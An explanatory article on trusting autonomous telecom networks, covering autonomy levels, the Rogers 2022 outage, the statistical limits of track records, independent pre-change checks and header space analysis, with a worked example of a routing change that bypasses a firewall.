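# Formal verification and runtime monitoring as grounds for trusting autonomous networks

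## What autonomous networks are and what it means to trust one

An autonomous network is a communication network whose management system monitors the network, decides what to change and makes the changes itself, within limits set by the operator. The operator is usually a telecom company, but cloud providers and large firms run networks too. Operators want these systems because they cut costs and react faster than staff can. But one wrong change can cut off every customer behind a device within seconds, so someone has to decide the system's authority, which is the set of changes it may make without human approval.

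### A network of four routers

A retailer, for example, might have one shop and one data centre, connected by four routers. A router is a device that receives packets (small blocks of data, each with a source and a destination address) and passes each one on towards its destination. Router A is in the shop, where the tills and the guest Wi-Fi connect to it. Router D is in the data centre, in front of the payment servers. Routers B and C are between them, so a packet can travel A–B–D or A–C–D.

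Every router has a forwarding table, in which each row pairs a range of destination addresses with the neighbour that should get the packet next. When a till contacts a payment server, A's row for the payment servers points to B, and B's row points to D. This packet-by-packet forwarding is called the data plane. The control plane produces the tables. Routers exchange protocol messages about which links are up and what each link costs, and each router computes its lowest-cost paths and fills in its table. Engineers set the costs in each router's configuration, a set of instructions that also defines addresses, protocols and filters. Here an engineer has given the route through B a lower total cost and has put a filter on B that drops any packet from the guest Wi-Fi to the payment servers.

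If the link between B and D breaks, A's row changes to C without anyone's approval. Routers have done this for decades. People call a network autonomous only when software also rewrites the configuration, which used to be the engineers' job. That software is often a controller, a program outside the routers that collects measurements from all of them and sends them new settings.

The engineer gives the controller an intent, which states the outcome but not the device commands that achieve it. Here the intent is that tills get an answer from the payment servers within 50 milliseconds and guests never reach those servers. The controller then runs a closed control loop. *Unlocking Digital Transformation with Autonomous Networks* (Artigiani, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from the European standards body ETSI, describes this as a feedback process that reaches and preserves a set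 of objectives with no intervention from outside the loop. Suppose the controller measures a delay of 80 milliseconds because B is congested. It makes the route through C the preferred one, measures again, and finds a delay of 20 milliseconds. The loop has worked as designed. But the filter is on B, so guest packets can now reach the payment servers through C, and measuring delay will not reveal this.

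The idea is older than the telecom programmes. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM, proposed computer systems that would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves while administrators only set high-level objectives. *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves* (2017), by Nick Feamster and Jennifer Rexford, applied the idea to networks. It called for tying measurement directly to control and for basing decisions on learning from network-wide data instead of hand-made models of single protocols. ETSI formed a group on "zero-touch" network management in December 2017, and in 2019 TM Forum, an industry association of telecom and technology companies, published a white paper with the scale of autonomy levels that the industry now uses. The newest element is AI agents, which operators are deploying to analyse network data, identify faults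 and recommend actions. According to TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026), which describes these deployments, operators eventually want the agents to execute the decisions as well.

### The autonomy levels

TM Forum's scale runs from 0 to 5. The third column below condenses its definitions, which appear in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*. The last column applies them to the retailer as an illustration.

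| Level | Name | What the system does | In the retailer's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operations | Helps with monitoring, while people carry out every dynamic task | An engineer reads the delay graph and edits the link costs |
| 1 | Assisted operations | Executes a specific, repetitive subtask that people configured beforehand | A script copies new costs to all routers when an engineer starts it |
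| 2 | Partial autonomous network | Runs closed loops for specific units, by fixed rules | Above 50 milliseconds, traffic always moves to C |
| 3 | Conditional autonomous network | Senses changes in real time and adjusts itself in certain domains, by programmable policies | The controller balances B and C as the load varies, inside a policy that engineers wrote |
| 4 | Highly autonomous network | Decides across domains, on predictions and customer experience, with models that keep learning | The controller foresees Saturday's congestion and picks the remedy: new link costs, or more radio capacity in the shop |
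| 5 | Fully autonomous network | Runs closed loops across services, domains and the whole lifecycle, partners' domains included | The controller also plans, builds and retires services without the engineers |

*Autonomous Networks, supporting tomorrow's ICT business* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier ETSI white paper, compares the scale with the levels of automation in cars and does not count Levels 0 and 1 as autonomous networks.

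The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for trust. TM Forum's *Where are operators on the path to truly autonomous networks?* describes it as a move from human-defined automation to autonomous decision-making. At Level 3 people have written the policy, so a reviewer can in principle read it beforehand and work out what the system will do. At Level 4 the system chooses the remedy itself, so a reviewer has much less to read beforehand.

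TM Forum's *GB1059A RAN Fault Management Questionnaire v2.0.0* is used to assess how autonomously a network handles faults in its radio access network (RAN, the antennas and base stations to which phones connect). For each capability, it offers four options, from A, the most autonomous, to D. These letters are not autonomy levels. For choosing a repair, option B requires a human to confirm the choice, while option A does not.

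TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) applies the questionnaire to Globe, an operator in the Philippines. When one of Globe's cells fails, the system on its own works out how neighbouring cells can cover the gap, applies the commands and checks the result. When the fibre link behind an antenna fails, the system proposes repairs and a person confirms one. The system then writes a work order with the exact position of the cut, and a field crew goes out. TM Forum's reviewer credited the fibre repair process as automatic execution (option A), which is a fairly generous use of the term.

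The overall score in the first review was 3.23, lower than the 3.41 in Globe's own table, partly because the reviewer found a well-automated chain from alarm to repair ticket but no business intents that the system translated into targets. Decision-making counts for 10% of the score and execution for 5%. The other 85% covers intent, data collection, prediction, diagnosis and drafting solutions, so a network can score well mainly by being good at diagnosis. Some of the evidence was also thin. For expiring security keys, the reviewer granted option A on decision-making although Globe had documented only an alert.

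### How far deployment has gone

Validated Level 4 operation has so far covered particular tasks. The first validation under TM Forum's present scheme, in June 2025, went to an Ericsson system that saves energy in the radio network of the Danish operator TDC NET. In October 2025 Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a national 5G network in Malaysia, obtained a validation for one element of its network, service assurance (Ericsson, 2025). The Australian operator NBN Co obtained one for a single service in June 2026. According to Ericsson (2026), NBN Co's system manages throughput on fixed wireless links during atmospheric ducting, a weather effect that carries radio signals unusually far and causes interference.

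DNB's second validation, for RAN fault management, is the most ambitious of these. Technuter's *DNB and Ericsson achieve level 4 autonomous RAN Fault Management* (2026) reported it on 17 November 2026. The validation covers three of five fault categories (equipment, communications and environmental), which DNB told the trade magazine Voice&Data account for 98% of its daily incidents.

The figure is DNB's own, but Globe's fault counts make it believable. At Globe, the same three categories made up 94% of 63,054 faults between January and October 2025, and failures of the external power supply alone made up 68%. But every fault counts equally in these shares. The remaining named categories at Globe, processing errors (such as an invalid parameter) and security events, are rare, but they are also the faults that the network's own settings or an intruder may have caused. A wrong automatic decision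 about one of them could easily do more harm than a slow response to a power cut.

Company-wide figures are much lower, and they don't agree. In the 2025 survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value and TM Forum, the average level across network domains was 1.9. In the same survey, 6% of operators reported Level 4, and 22% expected to reach it within three years. TM Forum's March 2026 report, summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, put most operators between Levels 2 and 3. It found that 21% of respondents reported Level 3 or above for their company as a whole, up from 19% a year earlier. Fierce Network also cites an Accenture study that found 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Combining the 21% and 79% would leave nobody at Level 2, where TM Forum's members say many of them are, so the studies must be measuring different things or different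 companies. TM Forum also concluded that its own evaluation tool was too subjective. The data probably don't support a more precise estimate than around Level 2, with Level 4 in isolated areas.

Operators stay below Level 4 partly by choice. Roberto Kung of Orange told IBM's researchers that forcing Level 4 everywhere makes no sense, and the researchers found that many domains stay at Level 3 because data gaps or regulation outweigh the extra return.

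For *AI Agents in Telecom*, the research firm TeckNexus scored AI agents at 50 operators. At 54% of the operators, humans still execute every action an agent recommends. At another 42%, agents complete routine work alone and people step in for exceptions. These figures cover all of an operator's agents, including those in customer service, where TeckNexus found the most deployments. It found no fully autonomous agent in network operations. The scoring is hard to check from outside because the firm sells the underlying data.

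Human supervision of exceptions is different from human approval of each change. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile US's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments, according to its technology chief, John Saw, quoted in Fierce Network. No team could have reviewed them one at a time while the storm lasted.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is an attitude of the operator: a willingness to hand over authority. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which has it if it does what it should. Assurance is the grounds for believing that the system has that property. (Telecom companies also speak of "service assurance", by which they mean keeping a service up to its promised quality. DNB's first validation was for that.)

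Many operators apparently trust their AI systems without having assurance. TelecomTV reports a survey by TM Forum and IBM in which 72% of operators believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy, while 14% could produce evidence for it. TM Forum wants its new governance certification to narrow that gap. The systems without evidence may still be good, but their owners couldn't show an outsider why. For the same reason, a network may reach Level 4 without having earned anyone's trust.

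The opposite error is to distrust a reliable system. A system that nobody trusts stays in the laboratory, and ITU's *Concepts and principles of trust for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2024) warns that it then loses the chance to learn from real networks. This informative text, from a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines trust in an autonomous network as "a measurable and quantifiable degree of the trustor's confidence" in letting the network govern itself with minimal or no human intervention. The trustor is whoever has the power to authorise this.

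The formal standard is ITU's Recommendation Y.3060, *Autonomous networks*, approved in September 2023. It sets out five principles: accountability, equitability, explainability, robustness and safety. It also distinguishes initiating trust from continuous trust, and the focus group's text describes how each could work. To initiate trust, the trustor orders an evaluation, preferably in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the live network), and receives the result as a percentage. The trustor then picks one of six grades. Under "fully trust", the system can run in all scenarios until the next evaluation. Under "tend to trust", it can run in a few scenarios at specific times, and under "fully distrust", the provider must rebuild it. Continuous trust means repeating the evaluation while the network runs, so that the trustor can widen or narrow the system's authority as it changes.

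This separation is useful because a system that deserved its authority in March may no longer deserve it in September. The definition is less sound, because the focus group defines trust as the trustor's confidence and then calls it the objective part of trust, which merges the operator's attitude with the system's property. A later ITU recommendation, *Trustworthiness evaluation for IMT-2020 and beyond with autonomous network functions* (2025), stays closer to the system's property and evaluates it by metrics and submetrics. The focus group's principles are also too general to check. Under robustness, for example, it asks that a network "function robustly throughout its life cycle", and no engineer can test a configuration against that.

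### The vocabulary of proof and monitoring

A specification states precisely what properties a system must have, so that engineers can check the system against it. An invariant is a property that must hold at every moment. In the retailer's network, "no packet from a guest address reaches a payment server" is an invariant. The 50-millisecond target is also part of the specification, but it isn't an invariant if the retailer tolerates brief peaks.

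A proof shows that a model of the network satisfies the specification in every case the model covers. Even this network has too many cases to check one by one. With 256 guest addresses, 256 server addresses and 65,536 port numbers at each end of a connection, there are about 280 trillion combinations. Formal verification therefore uses mathematical or exhaustive symbolic methods to reason about whole sets of packets. If the property fails, the verification program produces a counterexample, a specific case that violates it. In this network, it could be a packet from a guest's phone that travels A–C–D while the link between B and D is down. An engineer can follow that packet hop by hop, see that C has no filter, and add one.

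A checker is sound if every network it passes satisfies the specification, within the checker's model. A sound checker may still raise false alarms about a network that is fine. The guarantee holds only within the model because every proof rests on assumptions, which are conditions on the environment, inputs or equipment. One such assumption is that router C is running the configuration that the checker read. If C is running an older one, the proof does not apply to the real network.

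A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports whether the behaviour seen so far violates or satisfies a property. A monitor at D could raise an alarm at the first guest packet bound for a payment server, whatever C's configuration file contains, but by then the packet has crossed the network. Keeping it from the server requires runtime enforcement, which blocks, alters or replaces an action so that the property still holds. Enforcement could drop the packet at D or, earlier, refuse the controller's new link cost.

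## The argument for evidence before action

The retailer's controller met its delay target by a change that also let guests reach the payment servers. An operator who wants to catch such an error has to ask for evidence about the change before the controller makes it. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. One wrong change can disable a whole network faster than people can respond.
2. Neither a system's level of automation nor its past success shows that its next change is safe.
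3. Evidence exists that people can check without relying on the acting system.
4. So a system's authority should extend only as far as such evidence.

Software engineers made a similar argument earlier. Certifiers often asked whether developers had followed approved practices. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) proposed that developers instead produce direct evidence that their software is dependable. The claim that the software is dependable then no longer depends on whether the practices work.

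### The Rogers outage of July 2022

Early on 8 July 2022, one configuration change shut down the mobile, home and business services of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, reconstructs the failure.

Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network, the central routers that carried all its traffic. Distribution routers connected the core to the rest of the network and held a very large table of internet routes. A policy filter stopped them from passing the whole table to the core routers. At 4:43 a.m., staff cleaning up configuration files deleted the filter from the first distribution router. Routes flooded the core routers, which had no limit on how many they would accept. The core routers ran out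 of memory and processing capacity and crashed.

The core gateways began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the core had stopped processing traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many of them couldn't reach 911.

The human response took much longer. The incident manager opened a conference call after 47 minutes, staff reached the operations centre after two hours and seven minutes, and engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They normally reached the routers through a management network that itself ran over the core, and most of their phones were on Rogers. (Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in October 2021, when a maintenance command cut off the company's data centres and the engineers' own tools with them.)

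The first premise is therefore true of only some changes in some networks. A badly chosen antenna angle, for example, weakens coverage around just one mast. The network's design also affects how much damage a change can do. According to Xona Partners, a limit on accepted routes could have prevented the crash, and separate cores for mobile and fixed services would have helped to contain it.

The best-known example of the second premise comes from the same review. Rogers rated its first change as High risk and later ones as Medium. It rated the change that deleted the filter as Low, because its risk algorithm gave weight to earlier success and the earlier phases had gone well. With a Low rating, the change needed no extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or laboratory test.

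This account is fairly reliable. The executive summary leaves out the Medium step, and the review is inconsistent about whether the first High rating covered the whole upgrade or only its first change. But in every version, the rating fell to Low because earlier phases had succeeded. The reviewers relied mainly on the company's own answers, and the public version blacks out many details, so an outsider can't recalculate the rating. Still, Rogers had little reason to invent a flaw in its own algorithm.

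It is less certain that a High rating would have prevented the outage. The rating would have led to a laboratory test, but the test would have revealed the flood only if the laboratory's route tables had been as large as the live network's.

### What a clean record can show

The success of the earlier phases was some evidence about the team and its planning, but hardly any about deleting a filter, which is a different kind of change. Even if all the changes had been alike, how long a clean record would Rogers have needed?

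Let each change fail with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n changes in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an operator needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n has to be at least 3/p. Showing that fewer than 1 change in 10,000 fails therefore takes about 30,000 changes without a failure. If one change in the run fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

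The formula can also be used to calculate which failure rates a given number of successes rules out. If each of the five earlier phases at Rogers counts as one change, five successes rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence.

A controller that makes ten changes a day would need more than eight years to reach 30,000. T-Mobile US's network made about that many antenna adjustments in a few days during a single winter storm, but they don't meet the requirement because they weren't independent. The same software was responding to the same weather. If the software has a fault that only appears in a summer heatwave, 30,000 successes in one storm will not reveal it.

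A rate of 1 in 10,000 is also a loose target if "failure" means losing the national network. At ten changes a day, it would allow one such failure about every three years. Aviation has the same problem in a more extreme form. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) recalls that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted the authors' original paper on the subject. By the 3/p rule, a single machine would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to demonstrate that rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical testing can't establish such rates. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) finds that the most demanding requirements often lie near or beyond the state of the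 art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating dependability than achieving it.

All of this assumes that p stays the same while the operator counts. An update breaks the assumption, because the record describes the old program and even a bug fix can introduce a bug. New conditions, such as a new router model or a doubling of traffic, break it even without an update, because they produce situations that the record doesn't contain. A controller that retrains itself every week would have to make its 30,000 changes within the week. Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, also require an excessive amount of testing.

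Discarding the whole record after each update would be too strict, however. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how confidence in an aircraft type can grow in stages. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. But a regulator initially needs enough confidence for only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, they support operating a larger fleet for the next six. The method depends on evidence from design and verification that the software probably has no faults to begin with. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving vehicles, in which the calculated confidence governs each stage of deployment.

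*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record adds to confidence in a safety claim under new conditions, again for vehicles. Its example starts from 80% confidence in the claim and a 90% belief that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, where it levels off. The initial beliefs set this limit, and a longer old record can't raise it.

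Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, writes that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In a network, the promising cases are small changes that a stable program repeats very often. For a rare change that could take down the core, past success alone is almost no evidence of reliability.

The other half of the premise concerns automation levels. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates a system's authority from its knowledge, decision method, adaptability and interface. Google's traffic controller B4 decides by explicit optimisation and acts on its own within a fixed scope. A language-model assistant may have much broader knowledge but no authority to change anything. A high score on one of these dimensions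 is little evidence of a high score on another, and none of them measures whether a particular change is safe.

### Engineers are not verified either

People made the change that caused the Rogers outage, so the argument is open to the charge of a double standard. Operators give engineers authority because of their training and record, without proof that their next change is safe. If a controller makes fewer mistakes than engineers do, an operator who withholds authority from it for lack of proof is accepting more outages.

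Operators already ask for evidence about engineers' changes. Rogers had audits, approvals and laboratory tests, but the change's Low risk rating waived some of them. The argument for evidence before action applies to any change, whoever makes it, and following it would have stopped the Rogers engineers too.

The comparison with human error also depends on knowing the controller's failure rate. An operator can measure the rate of small, frequent mistakes, but by the 3/p rule, measuring the rate of rare, disastrous ones would take too many trials to be practical. And a controller's mistake can spread further. An engineer who misunderstands a router setting misconfigures the routers they work on that night, while a controller with the same misunderstanding can misconfigure every router within minutes.

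The objection holds for small changes. An operator that lets its engineers adjust antennas without a check has no good reason to require a proof for software that does the same job at least as well.

### Evidence from outside the acting system

In the retailer's network, a separate program can read the four routers' configurations, add the proposed link cost and compute that guest packets would take the path A–C–D. The result doesn't depend on why the controller chose C, so the check works equally well whether the controller is a neural network or a human engineer. The controller's own explanation or stated confidence would not be this kind of evidence.

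Rogers could have run an equally simple check by counting the routes a distribution router would announce without the filter and comparing that number with what a core router could hold.

The checker has to be independent of the controller in its data as well as its program. If both read the same outdated map of the network, both will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that records of a network's state often come from different tools, with different timestamps and names. They warn that a digital twin that no longer matches the live network can give false confidence.

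The checker is software too, so it also needs checking. In the Facebook outage, a bug in an audit tool let through a command that the tool should have stopped. A second checker for the first would need a third to check it, and so on.

Each added check can reduce the risk, even though the check itself must also be trusted. Deciding whether a change breaks a stated rule is usually a narrower task than deciding what to change, so engineers can examine the checker more thoroughly. The checker can also stay the same while controllers are replaced, so it can build up a track record that a frequently updated controller can't. A harmful change gets through only if the controller proposes it and the checker misses it. If 1 in 100 of the controller's proposed changes is harmful and the checker misses 1 in 100 of those, 1 proposed change in 10,000 does harm.

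That multiplication assumes the two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for separately written versions of one program and found it problematic, so the real figure could be worse. At some point people have to judge for themselves whether the rules are the right ones and whether the checker's assumptions fit the equipment.

Although such evidence can exist, operators may not have it. The usual source on this is a survey of 130 AI decision-makers at 130 operators, which TM Forum (2026) says its research arm ran with IBM's Institute for Business Value. About 94 respondents (72%) called their company's AI trustworthy, and about 18 (14%) could produce evidence for it.

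The survey collected managers' reports about AI across the whole company. It didn't test any system and had no questions specifically about software that changes networks. TM Forum also has an interest in the gap looking wide, because its certification scheme is meant to close that gap. The survey supports the limited conclusion that most of these operators couldn't yet meet a demand for evidence.

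### Authority as a claim that needs support

Zhang and colleagues, three of whom work at Nokia Bell Labs, develop the argument's conclusion in the most detail. They treat delegated authority as an assurance claim. Anyone who says that a system may change link costs without approval is claiming that its changes will stay within their permitted scope, satisfy the safety rules and be recoverable, and has to support that claim.

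They separate the power to propose a change from the power to commit it. A proposal should state the information it relies on, the part of the network it affects, the checks it has passed and the conditions for undoing it. The retailer's proposal would be a short document stating that the tills need an answer within 50 milliseconds, that the change affects the routes through B and C, and that engineers will restore the old cost if the delay rises. It would list the guest rule as "not checked", which should be enough to stop the change.

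The paper defines five degrees of delegation, from C0, where people select and approve every substantive action, to C4, where the network governs itself within a declared domain. At C2, a system handles routine tasks within set limits and passes unusual or risky cases to people. None of the 18 recent systems the paper profiles, many of them built around language models, exceeds C2. The scores are the authors' own approximate judgements, but they fit the paper's conclusion that the evidence does not yet justify giving language-model agents end-to-end authority.

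Authority in this scheme also expires, because updates void a clean record. After an update to a model, workflow or policy, the operator has to check again whether the old evidence still applies, and the system should work with less autonomy if it doesn't. According to the paper, rollback and verification can't make up for a controller that doesn't understand the network. The paper leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given change.

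TM Forum's version of the argument puts more weight on accountability. Guy Lupo, who leads its work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that autonomy without proven assurance is a "leap of faith". He thinks an operator must be able to reconstruct why an agent made a decision and check whether it had permission, and that logs aren't enough for this. A TM Forum project turns this into four controls: identity (only approved agents can operate), policy (the system checks every action against set limits), observability (staff can see what agents are doing) and evidence (critical decisions leave a record for auditors).

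These controls would stop an impostor, or an agent that exceeds its permissions. They would not necessarily stop the retailer's controller, an approved system making a change it is allowed to make. A policy that allows this controller to change link costs lets guests through to the payment servers, although the log will record the change. A policy that forbids guest packets from reaching a payment server would prevent this, but only if a program works out the consequences of each new cost. Evidence about who acted and with what permission is useful after an accident, but evidence gathered before action must show what the change will do.

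### Outages and reversible changes

Delay during an outage is also harmful. Each hour that Rogers was down, millions of people could not make calls, including some in emergencies. A controller that waits for proof before attempting a repair may prolong the outage more than a wrong repair would, and a wrong repair can do little further damage to a network that is already down.

This is a good reason to ask for less evidence in an emergency, but the Rogers case supports it less than one might expect. Xona Partners attribute the long delay mainly to missing logs, lost access and a wrong diagnosis, in which technicians first concentrated on the core routers when the fault was in the distribution routers. A controller acting faster on the same diagnosis would still have worked on the wrong routers.

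Rogers also had to restore service carefully. It limited how quickly phones could reconnect, because millions of them registering at once could have overloaded the network again, as the company had learned from an outage in April 2021. Operators can also do much of the checking while the network is healthy, by working out which repairs are safe for which failures. A partial outage calls for more caution than a total one, because a wrong repair can cut off customers who still have service.

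A more serious challenge comes from engineers who rely on rollback. If a controller tries a new setting on one router and restores the old one after 30 seconds of bad results, the worst outcome is half a minute of poor service for a few customers. Proving the setting correct might take more effort than preventing that failure is worth. This argument is right for many changes, and requiring proof for all of them would be wasteful.

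However, whether a change is reversible is itself a factual question. At Rogers, an engineer only had to put a deleted filter back, but the deletion had cut off the engineers who would have had to do that. They had also made several changes in the same maintenance window and couldn't tell which one to reverse. Starting with one distribution router gave little protection, because the core gateways began failing within two minutes of that change. The company hadn't configured automatic rollback on these routers, and Xona Partners consider it unclear whether rollback would have helped on the distribution routers. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the automation left its records in a state that only people could repair.

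Some harm also remains after a successful rollback. The retailer can restore the old link cost in a second, but that won't recover any card numbers a guest stole in the meantime.

### Evidence in proportion to harm

The argument doesn't survive as a demand for proof before every change. It survives in a graded form: a system may make a change without approval if the evidence is strong enough for the harm that the change could do, taking into account how surely and how quickly someone could undo it. In the retailer's network, that might mean:

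| Change | Possible harm | Undoing it | Evidence before automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the power of one Wi-Fi transmitter | Poor signal in a corner of the shop | Takes seconds and leaves no damage | A clean record of similar changes, and a monitor on signal strength |
| Prefer the route through C | Guests reach the payment servers | Takes seconds, but can't recover stolen data | A proof that covers every guest packet |
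| Delete a filter on route announcements | All routers fail and the controller loses contact with them | May require a visit to each site | A check of route numbers against router capacity, a realistic test, and a tested way back in |

Rogers already had a sensible rule of this sort, which required more tests and approvals for high-risk changes than for low-risk ones. The problem was the risk rating, which fell because other changes had gone well, even though deleting the filter could still do as much harm as before.

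Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. Xona Partners report that the new one would have put the change in a restricted category and therefore rated it High. They also caution that the algorithm is complex and that its quality will only become clear in use. Based on their findings, the CRTC accepted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that the company's measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

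A change's category is a reasonable first filter, but it isn't enough to judge the retailer's case. Controllers routinely change link costs, and doing so is dangerous there only because the guest filter is on B and not on C. Rating that change correctly requires working out where packets could go once it takes effect.

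## Proving where packets can go

In data-plane verification, a program uses a copy of every forwarding table to work out where every possible packet would go, without sending any.

The obvious alternative, sending test packets, can cover only a sample of the possible headers. Routers and firewalls usually look at five header fields: the source and destination addresses (32 bits each in IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol), the source and destination ports (16 bits each) and the protocol (8 bits). These 104 bits allow 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, different headers. At a billion test packets per second, trying them all would take more than 600 trillion years. Ordinary traffic is also only a sample, and *Consistent SDNs through Network State Fuzzing* (2019) warns that it may miss headers that generated test packets could cover.

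### Headers as strings of bits

*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) introduced a way to handle all headers at once. The method treats a header as a string of bits, regardless of what its fields mean. An x stands for a bit that can be either 0 or 1, so 10xx describes the set of four-bit headers 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011.

A program can calculate with these strings without listing the headers they cover. To intersect two sets, it compares their strings bit by bit. An x takes the value of the bit opposite, equal bits stay the same, and a 0 opposite a 1 makes the intersection empty. So 10xx ∩ 1xx1 is 10x1, while 10xx ∩ 0xxx is empty. The program can also subtract one set from another, so 1xxx − 10xx is 11xx. It needs subtraction because the rows of a forwarding table often overlap.

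Each device becomes a function T, which the paper calls a transfer function. Its input is a header h and the port p where the packet arrives (here a physical socket on the device, not a port number in the header). Its output is the set of headers and ports that leave the device:

T(h, p) = {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …}

The output has one member if a router forwards the packet and is empty if a filter drops it. Some devices also rewrite headers, so their functions return a different header from the one that arrived. The program can apply T to a whole set of headers by intersecting the set with each row of the device's table.

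A link is a function too, Γ, which moves packets from the port at one end to the port at the other. A path is then a composition of functions. If the set H enters router A at port p, the packets that arrive at D through C are

Γ(T_C(Γ(T_A(H, p))))

The program computes this for every path and takes the union of the results. If the specification is that no packet in H may arrive, it holds exactly when the union is empty.

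### A route around the firewall

Suppose the retailer has opened more shops, and its guests now have the addresses 192.168.0.0/16. The payment servers have 10.0.1.0/24. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share, so the guests have 65,536 addresses and the servers have 256, from 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255. The retailer has also replaced the filter on B with a firewall, F, between B and D. Packets can travel A–B–F–D or A–C–D. The invariant is that no guest packet reaches a server except through F.

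The controller finds that B is congested and moves half of the servers' traffic to C. To do this, it adds a row to A's table for 10.0.1.128/25, which covers the addresses from 10.0.1.128 to 10.0.1.255. A router uses the most specific row that matches a packet, so the new row overrides the old one for those addresses.

All the server addresses start with the same 24 bits, so the table below shows only the last eight.

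| Device | Row | Addresses in the row | Addresses it handles | Next device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0.1.128/25 (new) | 1xxxxxxx | 1xxxxxxx | C |
| A | 10.0.1.0/24 | xxxxxxxx | 0xxxxxxx | B |
| B | 10.0.1.0/24 | xxxxxxxx | xxxxxxxx | F |
| C | 10.0.1.0/24 | xxxxxxxx | xxxxxxxx | D |

A's older row handles only what the new one leaves over, which is xxxxxxxx − 1xxxxxxx = 0xxxxxxx. The check then goes as follows:

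1. Start at A with every packet from a guest to a server. The source has 16 free bits, the destination has 8, and the ports and protocol have 40, so this set contains 2⁶⁴ headers.
2. Apply A's function. Packets whose destination ends in 1xxxxxxx go to C, and those ending in 0xxxxxxx go to B.
3. Apply C's function to the packets that reached C. Its row covers all of them, so C passes the whole set on to D.
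4. Collect the packets that reach D without crossing F. Only the path A–C–D avoids F, so these are all the packets from 192.168.0.0/16 to 10.0.1.128/25.

This set has 2⁶³ members, so the invariant fails. Before the controller added its row, A sent no server traffic to C, so the set in step 4 was empty and the invariant held.

Any member of the set is a counterexample. In binary, 130 is 10000010, which starts with a 1, so a guest's packet to 10.0.1.130 goes through C and avoids the firewall. An engineer who tests the change with a packet to 10.0.1.5 will see nothing wrong, because 5 is 00000101, which starts with a 0, and that packet still crosses F.

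Better testing would have found this fault. Because it affects half the servers, ten test packets sent to random servers would all miss it only about once in a thousand attempts. Testing does much worse on narrow faults. If the new row had applied to only one server and one destination port, a random test packet would have had about a 1 in 17 million chance of hitting it, but the calculation would have taken the same four steps.

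Kazemian and colleagues point out that their method returns the whole set of offending packets, while general-purpose solvers return only one. Here the destinations of those packets exactly match the range in the new row, so the engineer can see at once which row to remove.

The method also works when packet headers are rewritten along the way. If C replaced each guest's source address with its own, someone looking for guest addresses at D would find none. The program follows the packets to D however their headers change, then applies the inverse functions to recover the headers the guests originally sent.

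### What the first checks cost

Each row can split a set into smaller pieces. In the worst case, a set of 100 strings that meets a table of 1,000 rows becomes about 100,000 strings, and the next router can split those again. Kazemian and colleagues argue that this rarely happens, because in a real network each string matches only a few rows. On that assumption, the running time grows with dR², where d is the largest number of hops and R is the number of rows in the largest table. This bound depends on how people build networks and isn't mathematically guaranteed. *A Precise and Expressive Lattice-theoretical Framework for Efficient Network Verification* (2019) notes that checking whether packets can reach a destination is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every possible network.

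The assumption held well enough at Stanford University, whose backbone had 16 routers, more than 757,000 table rows and 1,500 filter rules. On a 2012 laptop, Kazemian and colleagues' program took 151 seconds to build the functions, then 13 seconds to check which packets could get from the student dormitories' router to the computer science department's. The check confirmed the restrictions the administrators had written down.

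A search for loops took 560 seconds. The program started at each of 30 ports with a header made entirely of x's, which represents every possible header, and checked whether any part of that set came back to the same port. It found endless loops for packets to ten addresses, although a hop counter in each packet would eventually have stopped the packets. The loops came from an interaction between two virtual networks on the same equipment. Each had a working mechanism against loops and would have looked correct to a reviewer who examined it alone, but packets could cross from one network to the other and back again.

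### Checking a rule before the router gets it

A check that takes 13 seconds is too slow for a controller that writes many rules (rows of a forwarding table) per second. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) reduced the time to less than a millisecond for most changes by checking only the packets that a change affects.

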